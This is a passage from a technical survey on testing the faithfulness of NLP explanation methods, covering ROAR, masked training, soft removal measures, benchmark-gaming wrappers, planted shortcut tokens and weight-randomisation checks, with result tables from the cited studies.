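Hooker and colleagues' remedy is called ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain:

1. Train a classifier and score the parts of every training and test input.
2. Replace the top-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with an uninformative value in both sets.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on each altered training set and measure its accuracy on the matching test set.
4. Compare this with the accuracy after removing the same share at random.

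A method passes if removing its top-scoring parts lowers accuracy more than random removal does. On three image collections, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all failed. All three had appeared to work when the model was not retrained.

ROAR can mislead when a text repeats evidence, which is common. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it", if a method ranks "great" first, ROAR masks it, the new classifier learns to use "liked", and accuracy hardly falls. A small drop can therefore mean that the method is poor or that the text contains repeated evidence. Madsen, Meade and colleagues solve this with Recursive ROAR in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021). They mask 10% of the tokens, retrain, score the remaining tokens again with the new classifier, and mask another 10%. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should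 rank "liked" highly, so that the next round masks it too.

They summarise the result in one number:

RACU = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and performance with everything masked)

Suppose random masking gives F1 scores of 90, 80 and 50 with 0%, 50% and 100% of the tokens masked, and masking by a method's ranking gives 90, 60 and 50. The area between the two curves is 10, and the area between the random curve and the fully masked score of 50 is 25, so RACU is 40%. A RACU of zero means the ranking is no better than random. The table shows results for film-review sentences (SST), entailment (SNLI) and bAbI-3, a set of artificial questions that each require three facts from a passage.

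| Dataset and classifier | Attention | Gradient (L2 norm) | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, LSTM | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| SST, RoBERTa | not tested | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| SNLI, LSTM | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| SNLI, RoBERTa | not tested | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-3, LSTM | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |
| bAbI-3, RoBERTa | not tested | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

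No method was best for every model and dataset. Integrated gradients came first for RoBERTa on SNLI and last for the LSTM on the same data. It also took about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient, and Madsen and colleagues consider the extra computation rarely worthwhile. The SNLI figures cover only part of the task, because the procedure scored and masked just one of the two texts. With that text completely masked, RoBERTa still labelled 71% of the pairs correctly, since the other text often reveals the label by itself.

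Retraining can also leak the correct label. The scores in this experiment explain the correct class, so a method may mark "and" as evidence in positive reviews but not in negative ones. Masking then removes "and" from the positive reviews only. A new classifier can learn that reviews still containing "and" are negative, which raises its accuracy. RoBERTa's performance on bAbI-3 rose slightly at 60% masking. According to Madsen and colleagues, the leak can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more.

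### What a retrained classifier can show

A more basic limit of ROAR is that it tests a different classifier from the one that produced the explanation. Suppose an entailment model relies on "away", and a method correctly ranks "away" first. A new model trained without that word may learn to use "empty-handed" and do just as well. Recursive ROAR will find "empty-handed" in the next round, but neither it nor ROAR can confirm that the original model used "away". Madsen and colleagues accept this and describe what they measure as a property of an architecture on a dataset. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their scheme for classifying measures because it changes the model as well as its inputs.

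Hooker and colleagues defend retraining with an example. They generated data with 16 inputs, only four of which carry information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. The fitted model's accuracy fell quickly, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they started removing the informative inputs. They conclude that retraining evaluates the ranking correctly.

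But all 16 inputs also share a common noise signal. The best linear fit gives weight to the 12 "uninformative" inputs because they help to cancel that noise, so the original model did depend on them. A retrained model can manage with the other four, and ROAR correctly identifies these as the inputs that contain information about the label. The ordinary removal test correctly shows that the original model also needed the other 12, which is the kind of result a developer needs when looking for faults in a finished classifier.

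*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry attributions, so it may favour some methods because of how their scores spread over the input. ROAR can still help researchers choose features or compare architectures, but it is a poor basis for explaining why a particular classifier made a particular decision.

### Training with random masks

A developer who controls the training can instead train the classifier on cut texts as well as full ones. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of each text to every training batch, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. They use the resulting classifier for both predictions and the removal test. This training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. On randomly cut texts, the classifier's accuracy was up to 22.9 points higher than an ordinary classifier's,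 and the method of removing tokens hardly mattered.

This training changed the faithfulness scores considerably. The table gives them for BERT on SNLI, in percentage points. Random search tries many random rationales and keeps the one that scores best on the test. Parallel local search starts from ten random rationales and improves each with small changes. Every method could use about 1,000 passes through the classifier.

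| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary (lower is better) | Sufficiency, masked training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness, masked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| Parallel local search | −1.7 | 14.2 | 88.0 | 86.2 |

On the ordinary classifier, random search easily found fragments that made the prediction slightly more confident than the full text did. After masked training, even the best fragments it found lowered confidence by 15 points. Many of the earlier fragments probably succeeded because the classifier responded oddly to unfamiliar input. Integrated gradients improved on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, probably because it used mask tokens as its baseline and training had given those tokens a meaning. On the other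 four datasets in the main results, its sufficiency also improved but its comprehensiveness fell.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) extends the training to any amount of masking. Half of each batch stays intact, and each text in the other half gets its own masking rate, from 0% to 100%. Across 16 datasets, this training did not reduce RoBERTa's accuracy on intact texts, but it took roughly twice as long, and the larger version of RoBERTa sometimes failed to learn two of the artificial tasks. With every token masked, an ordinarily trained RoBERTa did worse than always guessing the most common label, while RoBERTa trained with masking did not.

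They also check whether the masked texts are familiar to the classifier, which earlier studies had assumed. They record the network's internal activations on randomly masked validation texts, then test whether the activations on the texts from the removal test could plausibly come from the same distribution. Only classifiers trained with masking passed consistently. Failing would be a clear warning that the texts are unfamiliar, but passing doesn't prove they are familiar, because a statistical test can miss a difference.

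The removal test then follows Recursive ROAR without retraining. It masks the top 10% of tokens, rescores the rest with the same classifier, and repeats. The next table shows how far performance on film-review sentences fell below the curve for random masking, averaged over all masking levels. Signed scores rank words that support the class first, while absolute scores rank influential words first, whether they support the class or oppose it.

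| Method | Signed scores | Absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (L2 norm) | not applicable | 12.2 |
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 7.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Occlusion | 51.6 | 16.6 |
| Beam search for the best masking order | 56.4 | not applicable |

Signed scores have an advantage here because removing only the supporting words can push the classifier to the opposite label, so comparisons are fairer within a column than across the two. Beam search, which optimises for the test itself, scored highest. Occlusion did best among the other methods in both columns, but its lead over integrated gradients was large only with signed scores, and the two methods tied on one of the artificial tasks. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar expected occlusion to do well because it scores words by masking them, and the test also masks words. Its lead over the gradient methods is therefore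 weak evidence that it would beat them on a different kind of test.

With masked training, unlike with ROAR, the classifier being tested is the same one being explained. But the developer has to choose masked training before deployment, because it cannot repair a test of a classifier already in use, and a new copy trained with masking may rely on different words. Decoders have no mask token, so Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suggest telling an instruction-tuned model in the prompt that parts of the text may be redacted. They did not test how well this works.

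### Blanking part of each word

Zhao and Aletras change the test rather than the classifier. Their soft measures remove part of every token instead of removing some tokens entirely. Each token needs a score *a* between 0 and 1. Soft comprehensiveness sets each number in the token's embedding to zero with probability *a*, while soft sufficiency keeps each number with probability *a*. If a BERT token has a score of 0.75, soft comprehensiveness sets about 576 of its 768 numbers to zero, and soft sufficiency keeps about 576. Both measures then compare class probabilities as before.

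The soft measures use the whole list of scores, so nobody has to choose a rationale length, and two methods that pick the same top words can still get different results. They also remove few words completely. But an embedding with most of its numbers set to zero is hardly a normal input either, and the soft measures don't check how familiar such inputs are.

The results of soft removal tests also depend on the size of the scores. Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged but keeps half as much of the text in the sufficiency test. Attention weights add up to one, so in a 300-token text the average weight is 1/300, and soft sufficiency would erase nearly everything unless the user rescaled the weights first. A fair comparison between methods therefore has to correct for how much text each method's scores keep.

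In the diagnosticity test, which pairs real scores with random ones, the soft versions did better than the ordinary ones in 16 of 18 comparisons, though their averages of 53% and 46% are close to chance. The change also altered how the methods ranked. DeepLIFT's scores beat random ones in 37% of pairs under ordinary comprehensiveness, the second-lowest share among five methods, and in 56% under the soft version, the highest.

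The soft measures have nevertheless spread to large language models. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) used the sum of these measures to compare ten methods on six models with up to nine billion parameters. The paper's own method, which scores tokens by adding noise to their embeddings, did best. Since the test also disturbs embeddings, this may be another method that benefits from resembling the test.

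### Classifiers that recognise a cut text

A text without its rationale usually looks different from a normal text, and a classifier can exploit that. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues built a wrapper that raises faithfulness scores without making any explanation better. It contains a second BERT model, which learns to tell whether an input is a full text, a rationale alone or a text with its rationale removed, and in the last two cases which label the rationale belonged to. With two classes there are five possible answers. The wrapper then acts as follows:

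- For a full text, it returns the original classifier's output.
- For a rationale alone, it gives the matching label a probability of 1.
- For a text without its rationale, it gives that label a probability of 0.

Users submit only full texts, so they see the same predictions and highlighted words as before. The table shows comprehensiveness on Movie Reviews, with the top 10% of tokens as the rationale.

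| Source of the rationale | Without the wrapper | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random tokens | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random rationales with the wrapper scored 0.65, far higher than the best real method without it. The detector recognised the type of input 85% to 94% of the time, which was enough to produce this score. Sufficiency on these reviews barely changed for the three real methods because the original classifier was already 86% confident on average when given only the rationale, which left little room for improvement.

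### Whether this matters when nobody is cheating

The wrapper's trick becomes a danger when someone optimises a classifier for the scores. Researchers can still compare several methods on one finished classifier if nobody trained it with the measures in mind, because nothing in its training would have rewarded the trick. UNIREX, however, trains a classifier to do badly without its rationale and well with the rationale alone. The classifier can achieve this by relying more on the chosen words, as intended, or by learning to recognise cut text. Both can produce the same scores, so the developer may not know which has happened.

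Hsia and colleagues reject the word "gaming" for such efforts. They argue that benchmarks are meant to make people compete for high scores, and that in a good benchmark this competition leads to real progress. By that standard, comprehensiveness and sufficiency fail as targets, though they may still be useful for diagnosis.

Searching for a good rationale can also exploit the classifier's odd responses to fragments of text, even if the classifier is unchanged. Hase and colleagues' random search did this on SNLI by trying enough fragments. A rationale chosen for its score on a removal test therefore needs to be checked another way.

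Scoring random rationales as well is an easy precaution. On an ordinary classifier, their comprehensiveness should be close to zero, as it was here (0.01). A high value suggests that the classifier reacts to the removal itself, regardless of which words are removed. This check would catch many accidental distortions but not a wrapper built for one explanation method, since the wrapper's detector might not respond to random rationales.

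### Two codes that pass EVAL-X

*Have We Learned to Explain?* proposes EVAL-X, a measure meant to detect select-then-predict models whose rationales are a code for the label, such as a full stop for every positive review. A separate evaluator model trains on randomly masked texts with their correct labels, then predicts the label from the rationale alone. The evaluator never learned the code, so it should not be able to predict the label from a lone full stop. If the evaluator's accuracy is close to the original model's, the rationale supposedly contains real evidence.

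Hsia and colleagues got two codes past EVAL-X, counting a code as undetected if accuracy fell by no more than ten points. The first code selects the words in the text that are most typical, in the training data, of the label the classifier predicted. On Movie Reviews, where the classifier was 92.5% accurate, EVAL-X was 83.7% accurate with ten such words and 92.4% accurate with 100. EVAL-X did detect the code when it selected five words or fewer.

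The second code tries the tokens of the text one at a time on the evaluator itself and outputs any token that makes it give the desired label. With the evaluator's weights, this always works if such a token is found. For the case where the weights are unavailable, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of the evaluator and used their votes instead. The real evaluator was then 83% accurate on 50-token rationales and 91% accurate on 100-token ones.

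The first code is more worrying for honest users. Its words are real evidence for the label, and a reader would probably find them convincing. But the method chooses them using only the classifier's answer, so it would choose the same words if the classifier had relied on the reviewer's name. EVAL-X tests whether a rationale predicts the label, so a method that just picks sentiment words can pass without being faithful.

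### Comparing scores between classifiers

Exactly correct explanations can get different scores on different classifiers. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear models of four inputs, all equal to 1. The first has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both models output 1, and their weights are the exact attributions. Removing the first model's inputs from most to least important gives cumulative drops in output of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, an average of 0.75. For the second model the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, an average of 0.90. The second explanation scores better only because that model's weight is concentrated on fewer inputs.

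How a model combines its inputs affects comprehensiveness just as much. In their "or" model, either of two inputs is enough to produce each part of the output, while in their "and" model both are necessary. The best possible removal order gives the "or" model a comprehensiveness of 0.6, and the worst possible order gives the "and" model 0.65, so a perfect explanation of one model can score lower than the worst explanation of another.

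Trained classifiers differ in the same way. On short Yelp reviews, the highest achievable score averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa trained on film reviews and 0.8 for a BERT trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the maximum for the first and low for the second. Edin and colleagues found 11 published studies that compare such scores between models. One is by Hase and colleagues, so part of the gap between their ordinary and masked-trained classifiers may come from different maximum scores.

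The repair is to find both limits for each text and rescale:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

Both linear models then score 1 for their exact attributions. The formula follows the algorithm in the paper rather than the printed equation, which subtracts the upper limit in the numerator and would give values between −1 and 0.

Finding the limits requires a search over removal orders. A text of 12 words has 479 million possible orders but only 4,096 different sets of remaining words, so a program that stores its results needs at most 4,096 classifier runs. For longer texts, beam search can approximate the limits. It starts with no words removed, extends each partial order by every remaining word, and keeps only the best few, such as five, at each step. It runs once for the upper limit and once for the lower. The number of classifier runs grows with the number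 of orders kept and the square of the text's length. With five orders kept and BERT as the classifier, the search took about a minute for a text of 100 words and ten minutes for 512 tokens.

Keeping five candidates at each step of the search was enough on most datasets, but the news-topic dataset AG News needed 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that some words in AG News matter only when several are removed together. A narrow search drops such combinations early, because removing the first word alone has little effect.

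They compared the rankings before and after normalisation using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
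| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation often changed the rankings of models a great deal, but it mostly preserved the rankings of explanation methods on one model. It can't change the order of the methods on a single text, but it can change their averages across texts, because it gives more weight to texts with a narrow range between the limits. Anyone who is only choosing a method for one classifier can usually skip it, though the SNLI figures are a reason for some caution with entailment.

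Large differences between models remained after rescaling. On Yelp reviews, DecompX reached a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT and 0.44 for a RoBERTa, both trained on film reviews. Edin and colleagues think the RoBERTa may fit the methods' simplifying assumptions less well, but have not tested this. Normalisation also does not solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because the search for the limits uses the same masked texts as the test. The search may find removal orders that work only because they confuse the classifier.

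### Testing the measures themselves

Choosing between an ordinary measure and a repaired one requires a way to test them. One such test, diagnosticity, is meant to estimate how often a measure rates the more faithful of two explanations as better. Chan, Kong and Liang prove that when random scores are used as the less faithful explanation, the estimate is off by less than ε, as long as the real explanation is more faithful than the random scores with probability above 1 − ε.

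Comprehensiveness beat sufficiency by 3.1 percentage points with BERT and by 0.4 points with the CNN. Under this bound, each figure could be wrong by up to ε, so the order is guaranteed only if ε is below half the gap, which is about 1.5% for BERT and 0.2% for the CNN. Their recommendation of these two measures over decision flips is much safer than any ranking between the two.

Diagnosticity can't detect the fault that Edin and colleagues found, because both explanations in a pair concern the same prediction by the same classifier. It is also a weak check for distortion caused by unfamiliar inputs. If cutting a text lowers the classifier's score by an extra 0.3 regardless of which words are removed, both explanations rate 0.3 higher, and a measure can still prefer the real one.

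Random scores are also an easy baseline to beat. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* gives a harder case, in which a model answers "No" to "Is Rihanna a researcher?" because it has stored that she is a singer. An explanation that cites the number of albums she has sold is unfaithful but far from random.

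## Tests in which the right answer is known

In a removal test, testers infer which words a classifier used from how its output changes when words are removed. They can instead make the classifier rely on words they have chosen, then check whether an explanation method ranks those words first.

### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues designed their test for developers who suspect that a classifier has learned a shortcut. The protocol has six steps:

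1. Choose the type of shortcut that a method should be able to find.
2. Add texts with the shortcut to a real dataset, labelled as the shortcut dictates, and build a test set in which every text contains it.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same architecture on the original data. Both should do about equally well on the original test set.
4. Check that the first model relies on the shortcut.
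5. Score the tokens of the planted test texts with each explanation method.
6. Measure how near the top of each ranking the planted tokens come.

They planted three types of shortcut, all made of invented tokens that occur nowhere in the original data:

- **One token.** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context.** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a third invented token is also in the text.
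- **Ordered pair.** The text contains both "#0" and "#1", and the one that comes first gives the label.

The last two imitate cues such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where "3" alone is uninformative and word order matters.

The test covers BERT and an LSTM on three datasets with two classes each. SST2 contains sentences from film reviews, each about 20 tokens long. IMDB contains full reviews about ten times as long, and Toxicity contains Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are toxic. The planted texts made each dataset 20% larger.

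To confirm that the models had learned the shortcuts, Bastings and colleagues ran them on the planted test sets. Accuracy was at least 99.7% in every case, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, no better than guessing. The planted labels don't depend on the original text, so about half of them contradict the original label. A model that gets nearly all of them right must therefore be following the planted tokens even when the rest of the text points to the other label. Averaged over the three shortcuts, accuracy on the original test sets fell by at most 0.6 points.

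Two measures compare each ranking with the planted tokens. Precision at k is the share of the top k tokens that are planted, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. Mean rank is how far down the ranking you have to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. If a method ranks one token of an ordered pair first and the other 30th, precision is 0.5 and the rank is 30. A perfect method has a precision of 1, and its mean rank is 1 for single tokens and 2 for the other shortcuts.

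### Which methods found the planted tokens

The table gives precision averaged over the three datasets. Integrated gradients used 1,000 steps and LIME used 3,000 samples. "Neutral token" means the mask token for BERT and the unknown-word token for the LSTM.

| Method and setting | BERT, one token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
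| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient of logit, mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients of logit, zero baseline | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients of logit, neutral token | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients of probability, neutral token | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
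| LIME, unknown-word token | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

On BERT, the L2 norm of the plain gradient clearly performed best. Its lowest precision on any dataset was 0.87, for the token in context on the long IMDB reviews. The L1 norm did equally well, and so did gradients of the probability instead of the logit. Taking the mean of the same gradients gave far worse results. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2021), who used the mean, found a planted token ranked first in only 12% to 13% of SST2 texts.

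The order was reversed for the LSTM, where gradient times input always found the planted token in single-token shortcuts, while the L2 norm usually found only one token of each two-token shortcut. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this. A perfect score on single tokens is weak evidence of how well a method handles harder shortcuts. On IMDB, the score for gradient times input fell from 1.00 to 0.35 when the token mattered only in certain contexts.

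Settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Raising the number of steps in integrated gradients from 100 to 1,000 changed little, but the choice of baseline mattered a great deal for BERT. LIME needed more than 100 samples on longer texts. Its precision for single tokens in Toxicity comments rose from 0.67 with 100 samples to 0.98 with 1,000, and 3,000 added little. LIME mostly worked better with the unknown-word token than with the mask token, perhaps because fine-tuning uses only the unknown-word token.

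Mean ranks on IMDB show how far a developer would have to read.

| Method and setting | BERT, one token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 22 | 50 |
| Gradient of logit, mean | 132 | 203 | 206 | 152 | 123 | 153 |
| Gradient times input | 106 | 214 | 189 | 1 | 212 | 24 |
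| Integrated gradients of logit, neutral token | 1 | 109 | 83 | 1 | 113 | 89 |
| LIME, unknown-word token | 2 | 97 | 56 | 1 | 82 | 40 |

These ranks may also explain why some settings failed. With BERT, the mean gradient ranked the single planted token first in 41% of the reviews, yet the token's mean rank was 132. In the other 59%, it must have ranked about 223rd on average, and the same calculation for gradient times input gives 257th. The reviews have roughly 240 tokens, so these ranks are close to the bottom, and the planted token apparently got an extreme score with the wrong sign. Ranking by absolute value might have fixed both settings, but Bastings and colleagues report no such results. A developer who uses signed scores should therefore look at both ends of the list.

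These figures come from one training run per model, so small differences between methods mean little. But the gap between the L2 norm and the mean on BERT is too large and consistent to be an accident of one run.

### How planted tokens differ from natural cues

An invented token that always indicates the label differs from natural cues, which are real words with their own meanings and are mostly less reliable. In entailment data, for example, "sleeping" often but not always signals a contradiction. A classifier might also process texts with invented tokens differently from ordinary texts.

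Bastings and colleagues made the models learn the real task alongside the shortcut, so the models resemble classifiers that people use. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so the model had to learn the whole rule instead of treating any invented token as a sign of the shortcut. In another version of the test, the shortcut always contradicted the text's original label, which gave the model even more reason to depend on it, and the results were very similar.

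The L2 norm's winning score may overstate how well it finds shortcuts. Invented tokens do not appear in pre-training, so their embeddings might produce large gradients for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. The ordinary texts with one inserted token could settle this, because a method should usually rank that token lower when it has no bearing on the label. Bastings and colleagues report no scores for those texts.

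Failing this test is more informative than passing it, because a method that misses a token that decides the label is unlikely to find a weaker cue, while one that finds the token may still miss weaker cues. The test also covers only shortcuts made of words, not cues such as text length or the overlap between two texts.

### Stitching texts together

The right answer can also be known without training a classifier on altered data. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, shuffled the sentences of a test set and joined them ten at a time. If a classifier labels the result "electronics", the strongest evidence should lie in a sentence from an electronics post. An explanation method scores a hit if its top-ranked word comes from a document of the predicted class.

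In their second test, a network reads the start of a sentence, such as "the link provided by the editor above", and predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. When the prediction is right, the top-ranked word should be the subject, "link". The table shows the share of hits for an LSTM on both tests and for a CNN on the stitched texts. Those texts came from Yelp reviews (positive or negative) and newsgroup posts (20 topics).

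| Method | Yelp, LSTM | Yelp, CNN | Newsgroups, LSTM | Newsgroups, CNN | Verb number, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Gradient times input | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Occlusion | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
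| LIME with short phrases | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Random word | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

LRP and DeepLIFT were the most consistent. On the LSTM, Poerner and colleagues treated the gates as fixed weights in both methods, because experiments by Ancona and colleagues suggested that LRP works poorly on LSTMs when the gates are included in the backward pass. The version of LIME in the table samples phrases of one to six words instead of deleting words at random. It did best on most of the stitched texts but poorly on verbs, because the subject and the words between it and the verb often do not fit in a six-word phrase.

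The L2 norm was successful at finding BERT's planted tokens, but on Yelp it did no better than picking a random word. Poerner and colleagues attribute this to its lack of a sign. A stitched review can contain both "delicious" and "filthy", which strongly affect the output, and the norm doesn't show which of them supports "positive". The planted texts rarely contain opposing evidence as strong as the shortcut, so this weakness has little effect on the results there. The comparison is not exact, however, because Poerner and colleagues tested no transformers.

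The known answers in these tests are less certain than planted ones. A positive review may include a complaint, and in "few if any events in history", "few" is a sensible clue to a plural verb although it is not the subject. Such cases lower every method's score, so Poerner and colleagues trust the comparisons between methods more than the absolute figures. Still, the answers depend less on human intuition than annotations do. In one electronics post, a method highlighted the surname "Kolstad", which the annotator had left unmarked. The name occurs 13 times in the collection, 11 of them in electronics posts, so the classifier had probably learned it as a cue.

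### Randomising the weights

If training changes what a model responds to, erasing what it learned should change its explanations. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. They also trained models on shuffled labels. Plain gradients changed, but guided backpropagation produced nearly the same picture with random weights, so it cannot help anyone find faults in a model.

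With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after the weights were randomised, but the signs of the scores were scrambled. Both methods multiply by the input, so the shape of the image remains in the explanation whatever the weights are.

This problem doesn't carry over directly to text. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, randomised a BERT sentiment classifier in the same way. The similarity between its integrated gradients before and after fell to around zero, though the experiment used only ten example texts. Embeddings have no visible outline to preserve, and summing the products across an embedding lets positive and negative values cancel.

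Gradients look worse in a larger study. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) compared the top 25% of tokens between pairs of models, for four encoders on four datasets. Overlap is the number of tokens in both selections divided by the number in either, so two random selections would overlap by about 14%.

| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained |
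|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% |
| Gradient averaged over noisy copies | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

In a test by Zafar and colleagues, only KernelSHAP clearly distinguished a trained model from an untrained one. But to make the untrained model, they randomised only the small classification layers on top of the pre-trained encoder. Most of the network was the same in both models, so we should expect some overlap in their explanations. They also reduced all the gradient scores, including integrated gradients, with the L2 norm, which hides the changes of sign that Adebayo and colleagues and Kokhlikyan and colleagues observed.

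Two further results that Zafar and colleagues count as failures can be interpreted differently. The two trained models agreed on 88% to 98% of predictions but often had different top tokens. Models can reach the same label through different words, so both explanations may be right. Explanations of untrained models often beat random scores on a removal test, but an untrained network still responds more to some words than to others, and a faithful method should find those words. *More Than Words* (2021) repeated the comparisons, scoring whole sentences instead of tokens. Sentence scores did better than token scores on both tests with SHAP, but on only one with integrated gradients.

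Randomising a model's weights can reveal that an explanation method is insensitive to them, as it did with guided backpropagation. Passing this test is only weak evidence that a method is good, because even a bad explanation can change when the weights do.

### Which passage a language model used

Researchers can also set up a test that shows whether a language model used a supplied text to answer a question. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) first asked each model a question without any text, then supplied a passage that contradicted its answer. For example, a model may remember that the football club Newport County is based in Newport, while the passage places it in Ankara. If the model then answers "Ankara", it used the passage, and if it answers "Newport", it used its memory.

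They built four cases:

- one passage that contradicts the model's memory
- one irrelevant passage that contains a tempting wrong answer
- two passages that contradict the memory and each other
- one irrelevant passage followed by one that contradicts the memory

They also swapped the order of the two passages to separate the effects of position and content. The tests covered four datasets and five decoders with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families.

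Three of the four explanation methods were occlusion, integrated gradients (both with padding tokens as the baseline) and the attention weights of one influential head in the last layer. The fourth, MechLight, is new. It calculates how much each attention head in the model raises the logit of the chosen answer relative to its rival, picks the head with the largest effect, and shows which tokens that head attends to. MechLight therefore requires the rival answer, which the other methods do not use and a user may not have.

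Sun and colleagues asked whether the highlights show where an answer came from. One measure is how much the five highest scores in the passage reduce uncertainty about whether the model used the passage or its memory. With one contradicting passage, the typical reduction was 19.8% for occlusion, 16.5% for MechLight, and about 9% each for integrated gradients and attention. With two passages, MechLight reduced uncertainty about which one the model had used by 24.9% and occlusion by 17.9%, so most of the uncertainty remained even with the best method.

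Integrated gradients did better at locating the answer word when the model had copied it from the text. This was measured by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the word comes first and 0.25 if it comes fourth. With one contradicting passage, the median was 0.345 for MechLight, 0.310 for integrated gradients and 0.175 for occlusion. Integrated gradients can therefore highlight "Ankara" when the model copied it, but they give little help in telling whether the model copied the answer or relied on memory.

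The task was harder on longer passages. Two of the datasets have passages averaging about 40 tokens, and the other two about 600 to 700. The datasets also differ in subject and style, so length may not explain the whole difference. On one of the long datasets, no method reliably ranked the answer word in its top ten. Sun and colleagues inspected the failures and found that the highlights were often on punctuation or words such as "The" in short passages, and on names near the answer in long ones.

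Position caused a more systematic error. With two long passages, occlusion and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one, which was next to the question, even when the answer came from the earlier one. Attention and MechLight tended to favour the earlier passage. Both patterns persisted when the passages were swapped, so the content of the passages did not cause them. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the bias comes from the models or the methods. But a preference in the models alone is unlikely to explain it, because the methods erred in opposite directions on the same models.

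Removal tests would have led to a different choice of method. For Qwen2.5-7B with one contradicting passage, attention had the best comprehensiveness of the four methods on both datasets that Sun and colleagues checked, while MechLight came third on one and last on the other. Yet attention was one of the two methods that revealed least about where the answer came from.

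## The 2020 comparison across three tasks and three architectures

The claim that gradient methods do best across tasks and architectures comes from Atanasova and colleagues. They compared six explanation methods on three datasets and three types of classifier, judging them on five properties. Their appendix lists the individual scores behind the overall ranking.

### Data, classifiers and methods

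| Dataset | Test texts | Average tokens | Average tokens marked by people | F1, BERT | F1, CNN | F1, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 9,824 | 27 | 5 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Movie Reviews | 199 | 835 | 56 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
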